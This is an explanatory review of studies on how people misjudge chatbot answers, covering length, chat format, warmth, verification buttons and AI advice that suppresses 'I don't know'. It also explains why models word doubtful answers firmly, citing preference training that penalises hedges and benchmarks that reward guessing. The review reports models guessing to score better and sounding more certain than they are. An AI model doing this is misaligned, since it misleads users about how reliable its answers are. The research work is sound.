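In the first experiment, 122 Americans each saw 40 questions with a model's answers and explanations, and estimated how likely each answer was to be right. OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and Google's PaLM 2 answered multiple-choice exam questions, and a small version of GPT-4o answered trivia questions.

### The calibration gap and the discrimination gap

The calibration gap is how much less closely readers' confidence matches the model's accuracy than the model's own confidence does. The discrimination gap is how much worse readers are than the model at placing more confidence in right answers than in wrong ones.

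Suppose a chatbot answers ten questions and gets six right.

| | First five answers (four right) | Other five answers (two right) |
|---|---|---|
| Model's confidence in each | 80% | 40% |
| Reader's confidence in each | 90% | 90% |

The model is perfectly calibrated, because four out of five is 80% and two out of five is 40%. The reader is 90% confident in answers that are right 60% of the time, so her calibration error is 30 percentage points. The calibration gap is also 30 points.

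Researchers measure discrimination by pairing every right answer with every wrong one and counting how often the right answer got more confidence. Six right answers and four wrong ones make 24 pairs. The model gives the right answer more confidence in 12 of them, less in 2 and the same in 10. Counting each tie as half, its score is 17/24, or 0.71. The reader's pairs are all ties, so she scores 0.5, the same as guessing. The discrimination gap is therefore 0.21. If she lowered every rating to 60%, her ratings would match the share of right answers and her calibration error would disappear. Her discrimination score would stay at 0.5 because she still couldn't tell which answers were wrong.

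The table shows what Steyvers and colleagues found. Calibration error is in percentage points.

| Model | Calibration error: model | Calibration error: readers | Discrimination: model | Discrimination: readers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 10.4 | 26.4 | 0.75 | 0.59 |
| PaLM 2 | 15.4 | 29.1 | 0.75 | 0.60 |
| GPT-4o | 14.1 | 16.5 | 0.78 | 0.59 |

Readers did only slightly better than guessing at telling right answers from wrong ones, whichever model's answers they read. The discrimination gaps were 0.16, 0.14 and 0.19. The calibration gaps were 16.0 and 13.7 points for the two older models and 2.4 for GPT-4o. The calibration measure ignores the direction of errors, so GPT-4o's small gap does not reflect a difference between the model and its readers. GPT-4o tended to be less confident than its accuracy justified, while its readers made far more errors of overconfidence than it did.

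The choice of questions probably made readers look more overconfident than they would be in ordinary use. The researchers wanted questions at every level of model confidence, so they included many on which the models had low confidence. GPT-4o was right on 63% of the selected trivia questions but on 85% of the larger sample they came from, so someone who knew roughly how well it usually does at trivia would have overrated it here. But the choice of questions doesn't explain why readers were so poor at telling its right answers from its wrong ones.

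Readers' opinion of their own knowledge mattered little. With GPT-3.5, people who thought they knew a topic well scored 0.60 for discrimination and the others scored 0.58, a difference that could be due to chance.

### Longer explanations

A second experiment, with 179 people, varied both the wording and the length of the explanations. The models wrote versions that began "I am not sure", "I am somewhat sure" or "I am sure", each in three lengths. Long versions were typically 64 to 115 words, depending on the model, and short ones 24 to 34. The briefest gave only the answer and the statement of confidence, in about nine words. Each question appeared about equally often in every version, so no version could have benefited from easier questions.

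Firmer wording made readers more confident in answers, as in the hedging experiments, and so did longer explanations. Readers were most confident in answers with long explanations, less confident in those with short ones, and least confident in those with none. The extra text did not help them tell right answers from wrong ones, as their discrimination score was 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 with none. Length therefore made readers more willing to accept answers, whether right or wrong, as Anna was in the earlier example.

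Steyvers and colleagues think readers processed the explanations superficially and took length as a sign of accuracy. However, the models wrote each version from scratch, so the reasons changed along with the length. One short, hedged explanation, about two colliding carts, ended by naming a different answer than the one it was meant to explain. Some readers may have preferred the longer versions because their reasons were better, though better reasons did not help them spot the wrong answers.

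In a small experiment with a newer model, people were most likely to recognise wrong answers of medium length. Friedman, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Not Too Short, Not Too Long*, asked 24 professionals to judge 15 pieces of reasoning by GPT-5, each between 42 and 150 words long. In seven of them, the researchers had made the conclusion wrong but left the preceding steps intact. They estimated that participants had a 54% chance of recognising a wrong answer of medium length, compared with 25% for a short one and 31% for a long one.

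The experiment had only seven wrong answers, so each of the three lengths had two or three, and each question had only one version. The errors in the medium-length answers may simply have been easier to notice. The margins of error are also wide, at 36 to 71% for medium answers and 17 to 49% for long ones. The experiment is better evidence that people miss errors than that any particular length helps. Readers could have caught these errors by comparing the conclusion with the steps above it, but they often didn't.

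### Wording that matches the model's confidence

The models' internal confidence separated right answers from wrong ones much better than readers did. Steyvers and colleagues examined what would happen if a model wrote "I am not sure" when its confidence was low and "I am sure" when it was high. With this wording, readers' discrimination between right and wrong answers rose from 0.59 to 0.69 for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o, and from 0.60 to 0.65 for PaLM 2. Their calibration error fell by 11.4 points for GPT-3.5, 6.6 for PaLM 2 and 5.4 for GPT-4o.

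These figures come from a simulation. In the second experiment, the wording that participants saw was unrelated to the model's confidence, and the researchers later kept only the ratings for which the two happened to match. A press release from UC Irvine (2025), the researchers' university, wrongly describes the wording as linked to the model's confidence during the experiment.

The researchers also chose the cut-offs between low, medium and high confidence that gave the best results. Averaged over all the cut-offs they tried, the improvement for GPT-3.5 was a little over half as large. But people who used such a system for a while might learn that its wording was reliable and respond to it more strongly, as players did in the trivia game by Zhou and colleagues.

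Wording that matches a model's internal confidence can only be as informative as that confidence. The confidence was quite informative in the experiments by Steyvers and colleagues, but much less informative in the puzzle-piece experiment by Poelitz and colleagues, where such hedges did not help.

Wording that matched the model's confidence helped participants judge the model's answers, but it did not make their own answers more accurate. This is because someone who learns that an answer is doubtful still has to find the right one. In the multiple-choice experiments, participants read the model's answer and then chose the same one 82% of the time. When they chose differently, they were right 33% of the time, while the model was right on 39% of those questions.

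All three models are now obsolete, and their error rates are a poor guide to those of current chatbots. The effect of length on readers doesn't depend on the model being weak. With a more accurate model, trusting long answers would mislead readers less often, because more of those answers would be right, but readers would be no better at noticing the wrong ones.

### Encyclopedia entries, chats and voices

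The way an answer is presented can also make it seem more credible. In *Conversational presentation mode increases credibility judgements during information search with ChatGPT*, Anderl, Klein and colleagues (2024) gave 1,222 people the same short texts on topics such as appendicitis and the Titanic. Some read them as encyclopedia entries, some watched a recording of a chatbot typing them out, and some heard a voice assistant speak them. Half of the texts contained errors. One correctly advised people who meet a wolf to make loud noises, but wrongly explained that this would keep the wolf from noticing them.

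People found information more credible when it came from a voice assistant or a text chatbot than from an online encyclopedia, even though they said they generally trusted online encyclopedias most. Replacing ChatGPT, Alexa and Wikipedia with unbranded mock-ups made no difference. People were also worse at telling accurate texts from faulty ones when a voice assistant spoke them than when they read them as encyclopedia entries. They were also worse at this with the chatbot in the second experiment, but in the first the difference between the chatbot and the encyclopedia could have been due to chance.

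People tend to believe what they find easy to take in, an ease psychologists call processing fluency. In these experiments too, people who found the texts easier to understand rated them more credible, so fluency may help explain why some readers believed more than others. But it can't explain why conversation made the same text more credible, because people rated the chatbot's texts and the encyclopedia's about equally easy to understand (5.95 and 5.97 out of 7 in the first experiment) and found the spoken ones harder.

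Social presence, the feeling of dealing with an intelligent being, did differ. In the first experiment, participants rated it 3.72 out of 7 for the chatbot, 3.41 for the voice and 2.49 for the encyclopedia. Anderl and colleagues did not vary this feeling independently, so they cannot show that it caused the extra belief. The gradual typing may also have contributed, since visitors to the French website compar:IA preferred answers that appeared gradually.

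In *Trusting health information from large language models, online articles, and discussion forums*, Zalass-Knyziak and Cantarero (2026) removed the typing by using still images. They showed 405 people in Poland four health claims, two true and two false, as an online article, a ChatGPT conversation or a discussion forum post. One false claim promoted drinking urine as a therapy, and the other was that 80% of people with high blood pressure need no medication. The table gives average credibility on a five-point scale.

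| Format | True claims | False claims | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Online article | 3.17 | 2.17 | 0.99 |
| ChatGPT conversation | 3.09 | 2.56 | 0.53 |
| Forum post | 3.20 | 2.83 | 0.37 |

The format had no detectable effect on how credible people found true claims, but they found false claims more credible in a ChatGPT conversation than in an article, and most credible in a forum post by a person. A belief in machine objectivity cannot explain why the forum posts were the most credible. Frequent chatbot users also did not find the ChatGPT conversations more credible than other people did.

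The formats differed in more than conversational style. The forum post had a username that suggested medical expertise, and the article had a photograph and sharing buttons. There was also no plain-text version for comparison, so it is unclear whether the conversational format made the false claims more believable or the article format made them less believable. People may hold articles to a higher standard and find a claim about drinking urine especially odd in one.

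### False health advice from a conversational chatbot

In *Chat but Verify* (Liao and Sundar, 2026), 477 participants believed they were helping to test a new AI health assistant. Each chose a question from a list, put it to the chatbot, and received a false answer in either a more or a less conversational style. McVerry (2026), in *Chatty chatbots can mislead users, but verification tools help, researchers find*, gives the example of a claim that ginger can treat cancer more effectively than chemotherapy.

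Participants found the false information more credible when the chatbot was more conversational. According to Liao and Sundar, the conversational style weakened the negative form of the machine heuristic, the belief that machines lack human judgement. In their explanation, the style removed a reason to doubt the machine without needing to convince anyone that it was objective.

That explanation is less certain than the effect itself. In an earlier conference abstract about the same experiment, Liao and Sundar attributed the extra trust to social presence instead. The two explanations are compatible, since a chatbot that feels like someone may also seem capable of judgement. But the researchers varied only the style, which could have changed both impressions without either one causing the extra trust.

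The experiment also tested a verification tool, which let people check whether evidence supported the chatbot's answer. The researchers randomly assigned participants to one of four versions:

- no means of verification
- a small icon warning that the information might be wrong
- a button that participants could click to check the answer
- a button that they had to click before they could continue

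Nearly half of the people who had the optional button used it. McVerry reports that trust fell only among participants who clicked a button, and that the icon alone did not lower it.

People who choose to check an answer may have been more sceptical from the start, so the results for the optional button don't reveal how much of their lower trust came from checking. Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne (2026), in *The Decision to Verify*, found that some people always verified a chatbot's answers and others never did. The compulsory button avoids this problem because everyone in that group had to click it. But every answer in the experiment was false, so any loss of trust was an improvement. The experiment could not test whether the button also lowers trust in true answers, which a useful tool would have to avoid.

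### Trusting a machine that seems human

In these experiments, a human manner tended to make people trust a chatbot more, which would be surprising if they trusted machines only for being machine-like. The result is compatible with the machine heuristic, because a friendly chatbot may still seem as precise and impartial as a machine, but with a person's flexibility. But as with source labels, the theory would explain a fall in trust equally well.

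Several qualities can make a chatbot seem human, and not all of them affect trust. *Anthropomorphism and Trust in Human-Large Language Model interactions* (2026) describes more than 2,000 interactions between 115 people and chatbots that varied in manner and ability. Every participant knew that the chatbot was an AI. Competence raised trust without making the chatbot seem more human, so trust is not just a result of mistaking a chatbot for a person. When the chatbot seemed to share the user's emotions, people found it more human and felt closer to it, but there was no significant effect on trust. Warmth and an apparent understanding of the user's state of mind affected both trust and how human the chatbot seemed.

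Yazan and colleagues found that a chatbot's warmth increased people's agreement with its incorrect answers, even though they had access to fact-checking tools. Politeness may work differently. In *Polite AI mitigates user susceptibility to AI hallucinations*, Pak, Rovira and McLaughlin found that a polite chatbot made people less susceptible to its false answers on a difficult quiz. These results need not conflict, because a chatbot can be polite without being chatty or affectionate, but they suggest that not every humanlike trait is harmful.

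In conversation, people may still trust an adviser more because it is a machine. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026), participants answered reasoning questions, discussed some of them with an adviser for up to five minutes, and then answered again. In one experiment, they trusted AI advisers 83% of the time and human advisers 65% of the time. The experiment didn't isolate the effect of the AI label, because the advisers wrote their own arguments and the AI may have argued better.

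Conversations with the AI also persuaded people substantially more than a bare hint such as "The correct answer is: A". A hint gives no reasons, so the difference combines the effect of conversation with the effect of being given an argument. Similarly, the longest explanations in the study by Steyvers and colleagues differed from the nine-word answers in more than length.

Participants in these conversations learned to distrust a consistently wrong assistant only if they were told the correct answers. With that feedback, they trusted a consistently right assistant 67% of the time and a consistently wrong one 21% of the time. Without it, even after several conversations, the consistently wrong assistant persuaded them 48% of the time and the consistently right one 38%. Jones and colleagues conclude that the two were equally persuasive without feedback.

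## Why chatbots state doubtful answers firmly

Hedges would help readers most on doubtful answers, but in the tests described earlier most wrong answers had none. This is partly because the human raters who judge answers during development tend to reject those that express doubt, and because most of the tests developers use to compare models give no credit for declining to answer.

### From raters' choices to a chatbot's wording

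To build a chatbot, developers first train a language model to predict the next piece of text in a huge collection of writing. They then usually fine-tune this base model on example requests with good replies, so that it answers questions instead of merely continuing the text.

Preference training comes next. Human raters compare replies to the same request and choose the better one. Developers use these choices to train a second model, the reward model, which scores new replies by how much raters would probably like them. They then adjust the chatbot to produce high-scoring replies more often. If raters choose replies without hedges slightly more often, the reward model can learn this pattern, and the chatbot will hedge less even if nobody asked for firm wording and its answers are no more accurate.

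Zhou and colleagues, who ran the trivia game with Marvin, also tried to find the stage of training at which firm wording appears. They gave exam questions to three versions of OpenAI's GPT-3, usually asking them to express certainty or doubt. The base and fine-tuned versions expressed doubt more often, while the version with preference training expressed certainty more often. Meta's LLaMA-2 models also shifted toward certainty between their base and finished versions, but the finished versions had both fine-tuning and preference training, so only the GPT-3 comparison separates the effects of the two. Six of the nine finished models tested expressed certainty significantly more often than doubt, but the smallest LLaMA-2 model expressed doubt more often.

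The researchers then tested a publicly available reward model on differently worded replies to questions about capital cities. Plain statements scored 4.03 on average, expressions of certainty 0.82 and expressions of doubt −1.86. A chatbot trained to score well on this reward model would learn to drop its hedges but not to add "I'm certain". Dropping the hedges is enough to make a chatbot sound sure, since players in the trivia game relied on plain answers as much as on ones that claimed certainty.

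The data behind the reward model showed a weaker version of the same pattern. Expressions of doubt appeared in 5.02% of the texts that raters rejected and 4.47% of those they chose. Expressions of certainty were also slightly more common in rejected texts (2.95%, against 2.72%). Zhou and colleagues conclude that raters are biased against doubt and have no general liking for certainty. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) says that raters often prefer confident answers to hedged ones and that models learn to maximise perceived confidence, which is more than these data show.

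Raters may have rejected hedged texts because those texts contained more errors, rather than because of a bias against doubt. In Zhou and colleagues' tests of finished models, 32% of answers that expressed doubt were right, compared with 53% of those that expressed certainty. A reward model trained on the raters' choices might still learn to penalise hedging, even in correct answers. The researchers suggest training raters to be aware of their bias, but this would do little if the raters were judging accuracy all along.

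### Errors in assertive text

But raters are not especially good at judging accuracy. Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, had several language models write news summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides. They gave the models hidden instructions to write either cautiously, as if unfamiliar with the topic, or assertively, as if very knowledgeable. Paid raters marked the errors they noticed, and the researchers checked 300 of the texts themselves for comparison.

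The raters reported too few factual errors overall, missing more in assertive texts and fewer in cautious ones. They thought the cautious texts contained more factual errors than texts written without an instruction about tone, but the researchers found fewer. The cautious texts tended to be shorter, so they made fewer claims that could be wrong. These comparisons exclude texts in which the model refused the task, which happened in 24% of cases with the cautious instruction and 3.5% without it.

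Other raters scored the overall quality of each text and tended to score the more assertive ones higher (a correlation of 0.68, where 1 would be a perfect match). This doesn't show that assertiveness raised the scores, since a good answer may also seem more assertive. In an earlier part of the study, refusing a reasonable request lowered quality scores more than any other fault, and much more than factual errors. Preference training on such scores could therefore discourage a chatbot from hedging or declining to answer.

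Hosking and colleagues have only preliminary evidence that this happened in practice. At the same rated quality, Llama 2, which Meta had fine-tuned with a reward model, wrote more assertively than Cohere's Command, which had learned from preference scores in a different way. The two models also differed in size and training data, so a proper test would need to start from the same base model.

### Tests that reward guessing

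The second pressure affects whether a chatbot answers at all. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts, it gave three different dates, all wrong.

Some of these errors begin with the base model. Birthdays follow no pattern, so a model can't work out a date it has rarely or never seen. Kalai and colleagues show mathematically that if 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear there only once, a base model should be expected to get at least 20% of birthdays wrong. A finished chatbot could decline such questions, but Kalai and colleagues argue that the usual tests give developers a reason to discourage it from declining.

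Most tests award 1 point for a right answer and 0 for anything else, including "I don't know". Some school exams also subtract points for wrong answers. If *p* is the chance that an answer is right and *k* is the penalty for a wrong one, the average score from answering is:

expected score = *p* − *k*(1 − *p*)

If a test gives 1 point for a right answer, deducts *k* points for a wrong one, and gives 0 for declining to answer, then answering has a higher expected score than declining when the probability of being right, *p*, is greater than *k*/(1 + *k*). With no penalty, this is true for any probability above zero. With a penalty of 3 points, it is true only above 75%.

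| Chance of being right | No penalty | Penalty of 1 | Penalty of 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.10 | −0.80 | −2.60 |
| 50% | 0.50 | 0 | −1.00 |
| 75% | 0.75 | 0.50 | 0 |
| 90% | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.60 |

Kalai and colleagues propose stating the penalty for wrong answers in each question's instructions, so that models can adjust to it. (They pair a 75% confidence threshold with a penalty of 2, but their formula gives 3.) Of the ten widely used tests they examined, nine gave no credit for "I don't know". The tenth gave partial credit, but under its marking guide "I don't know" could still score lower than an answer rated fair despite containing invented facts.

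OpenAI's article about the paper, *Why language models hallucinate* (2025), compares two of the company's models on SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions. The last two columns of this table show scores for 100 questions under different rules.

| Model | Declined | Right | Wrong | Score, no penalty | Score, penalty of 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 1% | 24% | 75% | 24 | −201 |
| gpt-5-thinking-mini | 52% | 22% | 26% | 22 | −56 |

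The older model, o4-mini, scores 2 points higher than the newer model when wrong answers carry no penalty, although it gave nearly three times as many of them. With a penalty of 3 for each wrong answer, it scores far lower, and a model that declined every question would score higher than both.

The argument shows which strategy earns the most points, but it doesn't measure how much of a real chatbot's guessing comes from such tests. OpenAI's example suggests that developers can resist the incentive, because the company released a model that declined half the questions while most tests still gave no credit for declining. Kalai and colleagues also acknowledge that people have long known about the problem with this kind of scoring. They object that researchers keep adding specialised tests for invented facts while the best-known rankings still reward guessing.

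### How often current models guess

Artificial Analysis, a firm that compares AI models, has a test that penalises wrong answers. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) describes the original version, which has 6,000 questions on 42 topics. Its main score subtracts wrong answers from right ones and ignores questions the model declined, so guessing raises the score on average only when the chance of being right is above 50%.

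The firm also reports what it calls a hallucination rate. This is the number of wrong answers divided by the number of all responses that were not correct, including partial answers and questions the model declined. In other words, it shows how often a model gave a wrong answer when it could have admitted that it didn't know. Leading models differ widely:

| Model | Developer | Effort setting | Wrong answers as a share of all responses that were not correct |
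|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | Maximum | 59% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | Maximum | 50% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | Google | High | 11% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | Google | High | 4% |

The GPT-6.2 Astra figure comes from Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026), published in November, and the other three come from the firm's October results. The rate can change with the effort setting, which controls how much computation a model uses on a question. Gemini 4 Carbon guessed wrongly only 4% of the time at medium effort, according to Artificial Analysis' current results page, *AA-Omniscience v1.1*.

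A model with a high rate may still give few wrong answers overall. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 answered 79% of the questions correctly, more than any other model, and had a main score of 67. The difference implies that it answered about 12% wrongly, more than half of the 21% it did not get right. By contrast, LFM3-1.7B, a very small model, had a rate of only 8%. A model with little knowledge may more easily recognise what it can't answer. OpenAI gives the example of a small model that has no knowledge of Māori and can simply say so, whereas a model with some knowledge has to estimate whether it has enough.

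The rate can also change quickly from one model to the next. Artificial Analysis (2026) reported in September that GPT-6 Astra had a rate of 51%, down from 92% for its predecessor. The firm has since removed questions that had become too easy, so the 51% figure is not directly comparable with the 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra.

None of these figures measures how firmly a chatbot words its answers. A chatbot that writes "I'm not sure, but I think the treaty dates from 1847" has still guessed, and if the date is wrong, the answer is wrong despite the hedge. Another chatbot might decline every doubtful question and answer the rest without hedging, which would be reasonable if those answers were nearly always right. The test therefore can't show whether GPT-6.2 Astra words its wrong answers more firmly than Gemini 4 Argon does.

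### Internal, worded and perceived confidence

Suppose a chatbot calculates a 60% probability that a crack in a homeowner's kitchen wall is cosmetic. That probability is its internal confidence. It tells her that the crack is cosmetic, and this unqualified statement is its worded confidence. She takes the answer as almost certain, which is the confidence she perceives.

How confidently a chatbot words an answer can influence readers even when the wording reflects the model's internal confidence only very loosely. *Epistemic Integrity in Large Language Models* (2024) used a computer model to score how assertive explanations were. These scores had a correlation of only 0.064 with the internal certainty of the model that wrote the explanations, but 0.55 with how assertive human readers found them.

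Terranova, Birch and Ross (2026), in *Internal, Verbalised, and Perceived Confidence in Multilingual LLMs*, compared the three kinds of confidence in English, French, German, Italian, Japanese, Chinese and Hindi. They tested 23 versions of small and medium-sized models on 1,000 multiple-choice questions in each language, and measured confidence in four ways:

- the probability the model gave to its chosen option
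- how often it chose the same option when asked ten times
- the hedges or firm phrases in its answer
- a percentage that it stated

The option probabilities matched the models' accuracy best, followed by the repeated answers and then the wording. The stated percentages matched it worst and tended to be round figures such as 25%, 50% or 75%. Models also sometimes expressed too little confidence, even less than 25% on questions with four options, where a random guess would be right a quarter of the time.

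When Terranova and colleagues removed the answer options and had some of the models write freely, the models' internal probabilities became less accurate than their wording. In free writing, those probabilities largely reflect how predictable the next words are, and a false sentence can be very predictable. So the results above don't mean that every chatbot has an accurate estimate of its own reliability that its wording doesn't reflect.

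Further training can also change a base model's internal confidence. Kalai and colleagues reprint OpenAI's results for GPT-4 on multiple-choice questions, which show that the base model was well calibrated but became less so after reinforcement learning, the method behind much preference training. Terranova and colleagues found a similar decline in newer models after instruction tuning, which trains a base model to follow requests. But the tuned models were better at separating right answers from wrong ones, and the confidence they stated in words matched their accuracy more closely than the base models' did.

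That last result may be compatible with Zhou and colleagues' finding that preference training made models express certainty more often. Zhou and colleagues counted firm and doubtful phrases, while Terranova and colleagues checked whether the wording matched the answers' accuracy. Base models are also poor at following requests to express confidence, so tuning could improve the match just by making them better at following instructions. Terranova and colleagues did not isolate the effect of preference training, so their results neither confirm nor refute the idea that raters' choices make chatbots sound firmer.

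Terranova and colleagues had about ten native speakers of each language read answers with various hedges and firm phrases, then give a lowest and a highest percentage for how confident the AI sounded in each answer. In English, the average range ran from 39% to 61%, so even people who share a language may interpret the same phrase quite differently. Italian and Hindi speakers rated the most doubtful phrases as more confident than speakers of most other languages did, and Japanese speakers rated the firmest phrases as less confident. Yet in the experiment by Rathi and colleagues, people relied on firm answers more often in Japanese than in English, so reliance depends on more than how confident an answer sounds.

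Simply telling a model to hedge when uncertain can reduce some of the mismatch between its wording and its accuracy. Tao, Yeh and colleagues (2025), in *Can Large Language Models Express Uncertainty Like Human?*, asked models factual questions with and without such an instruction. For GPT-5 mini on SimpleQA, the instruction cut the average gap between worded confidence and accuracy from 48 percentage points to 34. The wording also became better at distinguishing right answers from wrong ones, with the discrimination score rising from 0.76 to 0.81. The model could evidently express uncertainty better than it did by default, but the remaining gap is still large.

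## Wrong AI answers and the willingness to say "I don't know"

Chatbots often guess when they could decline to answer, and the people who use them also choose between guessing and declining. Someone who doubts every answer they can think of may say that they don't know, which psychologists call suspension of judgment. Most of the experiments described so far did not measure this, because participants had to choose an answer whether or not they had help.

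*AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026) uses that willingness as its main measure. Across five experiments, the researchers asked 3,132 people six questions about visual details in films, such as the colour of the team's uniform in *Bend It Like Beckham*. Participants could always decline to answer, and some could also get an answer from an AI model, Step 3.5 Flash. The researchers chose details that online text rarely mentions, so that the model would nearly always be wrong. People who follow a chatbot in ordinary life may just be following a good source, but the model's accuracy on this task could not justify following it.

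### Fewer withheld answers

In the first experiment, participants without AI withheld 36% of their answers, while those who could consult the AI withheld 6%. A blank, an "I don't know" or random typing counted as a withheld answer, but a tentative guess such as "green?" did not. The model failed to respond to about a tenth of requests, so the researchers repeated the experiment with three stored answers to each question and showed one at random to anyone who asked. This time, participants without AI withheld 44% of their answers, and those who could consult it withheld 3%.

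The other three experiments also paid half of the participants for accuracy. The table gives shares of all six questions.

| Experiment | People | Paid for accuracy | Withheld: no AI | Withheld: AI | Correct: no AI | Correct: AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1a | 314 | No | 36% | 6% | – | – |
| 1b | 310 | No | 44% | 3% | – | – |
| 2 | 812 | No | 17% | 1% | 28% | 10% |
| 2 | | Yes | 21% | 2% | 33% | 17% |
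| 3 | 843 | No | 32% | 2% | 28% | 11% |
| 3 | | Yes | 41% | 8% | 27% | 16% |
| 4 | 853 | No | 35% | 1% | 27% | 7% |
| 4 | | Yes | 39% | 7% | 27% | 14% |

People with AI answered more questions but got fewer right, so some of them must have missed questions they would have answered correctly on their own.

In Experiment 2, participants also rated their confidence in each answer from 0 to 100. Without AI or payment, their average confidence was 29.6 and they were right 28% of the time, so on average they judged their accuracy well. With AI, their average confidence was 75.9 and they were right 10% of the time. Withheld answers, which presumably got low ratings, could explain only a small part of the difference in confidence. Even if participants without AI had rated every withheld answer at zero, their average for the answers they gave would be only about 36.

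The Next Web's *AI advice made people three times less accurate but twice as confident* reports this rise in confidence alongside the fall in withheld answers from 44% to 3%, but the two results come from different experiments. People withheld far fewer answers in Experiment 2 even without AI, perhaps because having to rate their confidence encouraged them to guess.

### Paying for accuracy

The paid participants earned 10 cents for a right answer, lost 10 cents for a wrong one and got nothing for withholding. Marcoccia and colleagues predicted that payment would make people withhold more answers, but that this effect would be smaller when AI was available, because a fluent answer would tempt people to respond anyway. None of the three experiments found that AI reduced the effect of payment.

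In Experiment 2, payment had almost no effect even without AI, so there was little for AI to weaken. Payment raised withholding by 4 percentage points without AI and by less than 1 point with it, and neither change was statistically reliable. The researchers had explained the payment only once, at the start, so in Experiment 3 they repeated the explanation with every question. Withholding then rose by 9 points without AI and by 6 points with it. In Experiment 4, it rose by 5 points without AI and by 6 points with it.

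The researchers conclude that payment and AI act largely independently. But the margin of error on the interaction was 7 to 8 points either way, about as large as the effect of payment itself, so the data are also compatible with a weaker version of their prediction. The conclusion also depends on comparing the rates by subtraction. If they are compared as ratios, payment mattered more when AI was available: in Experiment 3, it more than quadrupled the rate of withholding among people with AI and multiplied it by only about 1.3 among people without it.

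The payment rule gave participants who believed the AI no reason to decline a question. Like a test that deducts one point for each wrong answer, it made answering worthwhile on average whenever the chance of being right was above 50%. Paid participants with AI reported an average confidence of 73.5, so by their own estimate they should usually have answered, but that estimate was too high. At the rates in Experiment 3, a paid participant with AI would lose about 36 cents over six questions and one without it about 3 cents, so both would have done better to decline every question.

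Payment made people follow the AI less. In Experiment 3, paid participants asked for its advice on 4.53 of the six questions, compared with 5.27 for unpaid participants, and they gave more correct answers. Payment did not improve the scores of people without AI in that experiment, so the gain probably came from ignoring bad advice. Some participants may instead have looked up answers elsewhere, but the researchers did not record whether they did.

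### Advice that nobody requested

In the four earlier experiments, people chose whether to consult the AI. Experiment 4 showed its answer beside every question, much as some search engines place an AI summary above their results. Withholding fell from 35% to 1% without payment and from 39% to 7% with it. These drops were about the same as when people had to ask for the AI's answer, so the effect doesn't depend on people choosing to seek help.

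Unpaid participants in this experiment seem to have copied nearly every answer they were shown. The researchers describe all 18 stored answers as incorrect, but one, that the turtle in the film *Momo* is green, is correct under their own marking guide. Another is that the uniforms are white with dark blue trim, and the guide lists "white" as acceptable. Someone who copied every answer would therefore score about 6%, or 11% if the marker also accepted the one about the uniforms. Unpaid participants scored 7%, while paid participants scored 14%. The paid participants could not avoid seeing the advice, so they must have rejected more of it.

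### Cognitive surrender

Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, use the term "cognitive surrender" for adopting an AI's answer uncritically. They distinguish it from cognitive offloading, where a person hands over part of a task but keeps thinking about it, as when an accountant uses a calculator. Their experiments had no "I don't know" option but, unlike the film experiments, did include correct AI advice.

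Participants attempted seven puzzles from the Cognitive Reflection Test, each with a tempting wrong answer. Some could consult ChatGPT, which had hidden instructions to give either the right answer or the tempting wrong one, with a short explanation. In the first experiment, which had 359 participants, those with access to the chatbot opened it on just over half of the puzzles. When they did, they followed 92.7% of its right answers and 79.8% of its wrong ones.

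In the third experiment, half of the 450 participants could earn 20 cents and a lottery entry for each correct answer, and learned after every puzzle whether they were right. The table shows the share of puzzles that people solved, whether or not they opened the chatbot.

| Experiment | No AI | AI primed with right answer | AI primed with wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 45.8% | 71.0% | 31.5% |
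| 3, no payment or feedback | 42.4% | 68.5% | 30.7% |
| 3, payment and feedback | 64.2% | 81.0% | 45.5% |

With payment and feedback, people rejected 42.3% of the wrong answers they saw, compared with 20.0% without. Shaw and Nave take this as a reduction in cognitive surrender. But people also became much better at the puzzles without AI, so bad advice could lower their accuracy further. A faulty chatbot lowered it by about 19 percentage points with payment and feedback, and 12 without. Accuracy without AI was measured on only one puzzle per person, so the difference between those drops is uncertain, but the results don't suggest that payment and feedback reduced the harm.

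The second experiment gave half of its 485 participants 30 seconds per puzzle. The time limit cut the share of puzzles that people solved without AI from 46.9% to 32.6%. Under the same limit, people who used the chatbot at least twice solved 71.3% of the puzzles when it was primed with the right answer and 12.1% when it was primed with the wrong one.

"Surrender" describes a state of mind, but the experiments recorded only people's answers. Across the three studies, when people consulted a faulty chatbot, Shaw and Nave classified 73.2% of cases as surrender because the person gave the same wrong answer as the chatbot. But people tend to give these wrong answers to this kind of puzzle on their own. Someone who had reached the wrong answer before asking the chatbot to check it would still count as having surrendered.

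In the first experiment, people with a faulty chatbot solved 14.3 percentage points fewer puzzles than people without AI. They opened the chatbot on only 52.8% of those puzzles, so its advice could affect only those answers. By a rough calculation, bad advice made about 27 of every 100 of those answers wrong that would otherwise have been right (14.3 / 0.528). People followed the advice in about 80 of every 100, so roughly 53 of those 80 answers would have been wrong anyway.

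### Confidence in the answer and in oneself

In the first puzzle experiment, access to the chatbot also raised people's confidence from 65.3% to 77.0%. Some increase was justified, because the right and wrong advice together made them about 5 percentage points more accurate, but their confidence rose by more than twice that.

Jones and colleagues found a much larger change in their first experiment, in which participants discussed reasoning questions with an adviser. The experiment ended with a question each participant had been unsure about, and the AI always argued against the participant's answer. Average confidence rose from 21% before the conversation to 76% after, while accuracy went from 51% to 47%.

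A person who copies an answer from a source they trust can be sure of the answer without becoming more confident in themselves, so being sure of an AI's answer doesn't show that the AI's confidence has passed to the user. The film experiments measured only confidence in the answer. Colombatto and colleagues asked people separately about their confidence in themselves and in the AI, before and after they planned events such as a camping trip or a dinner party.

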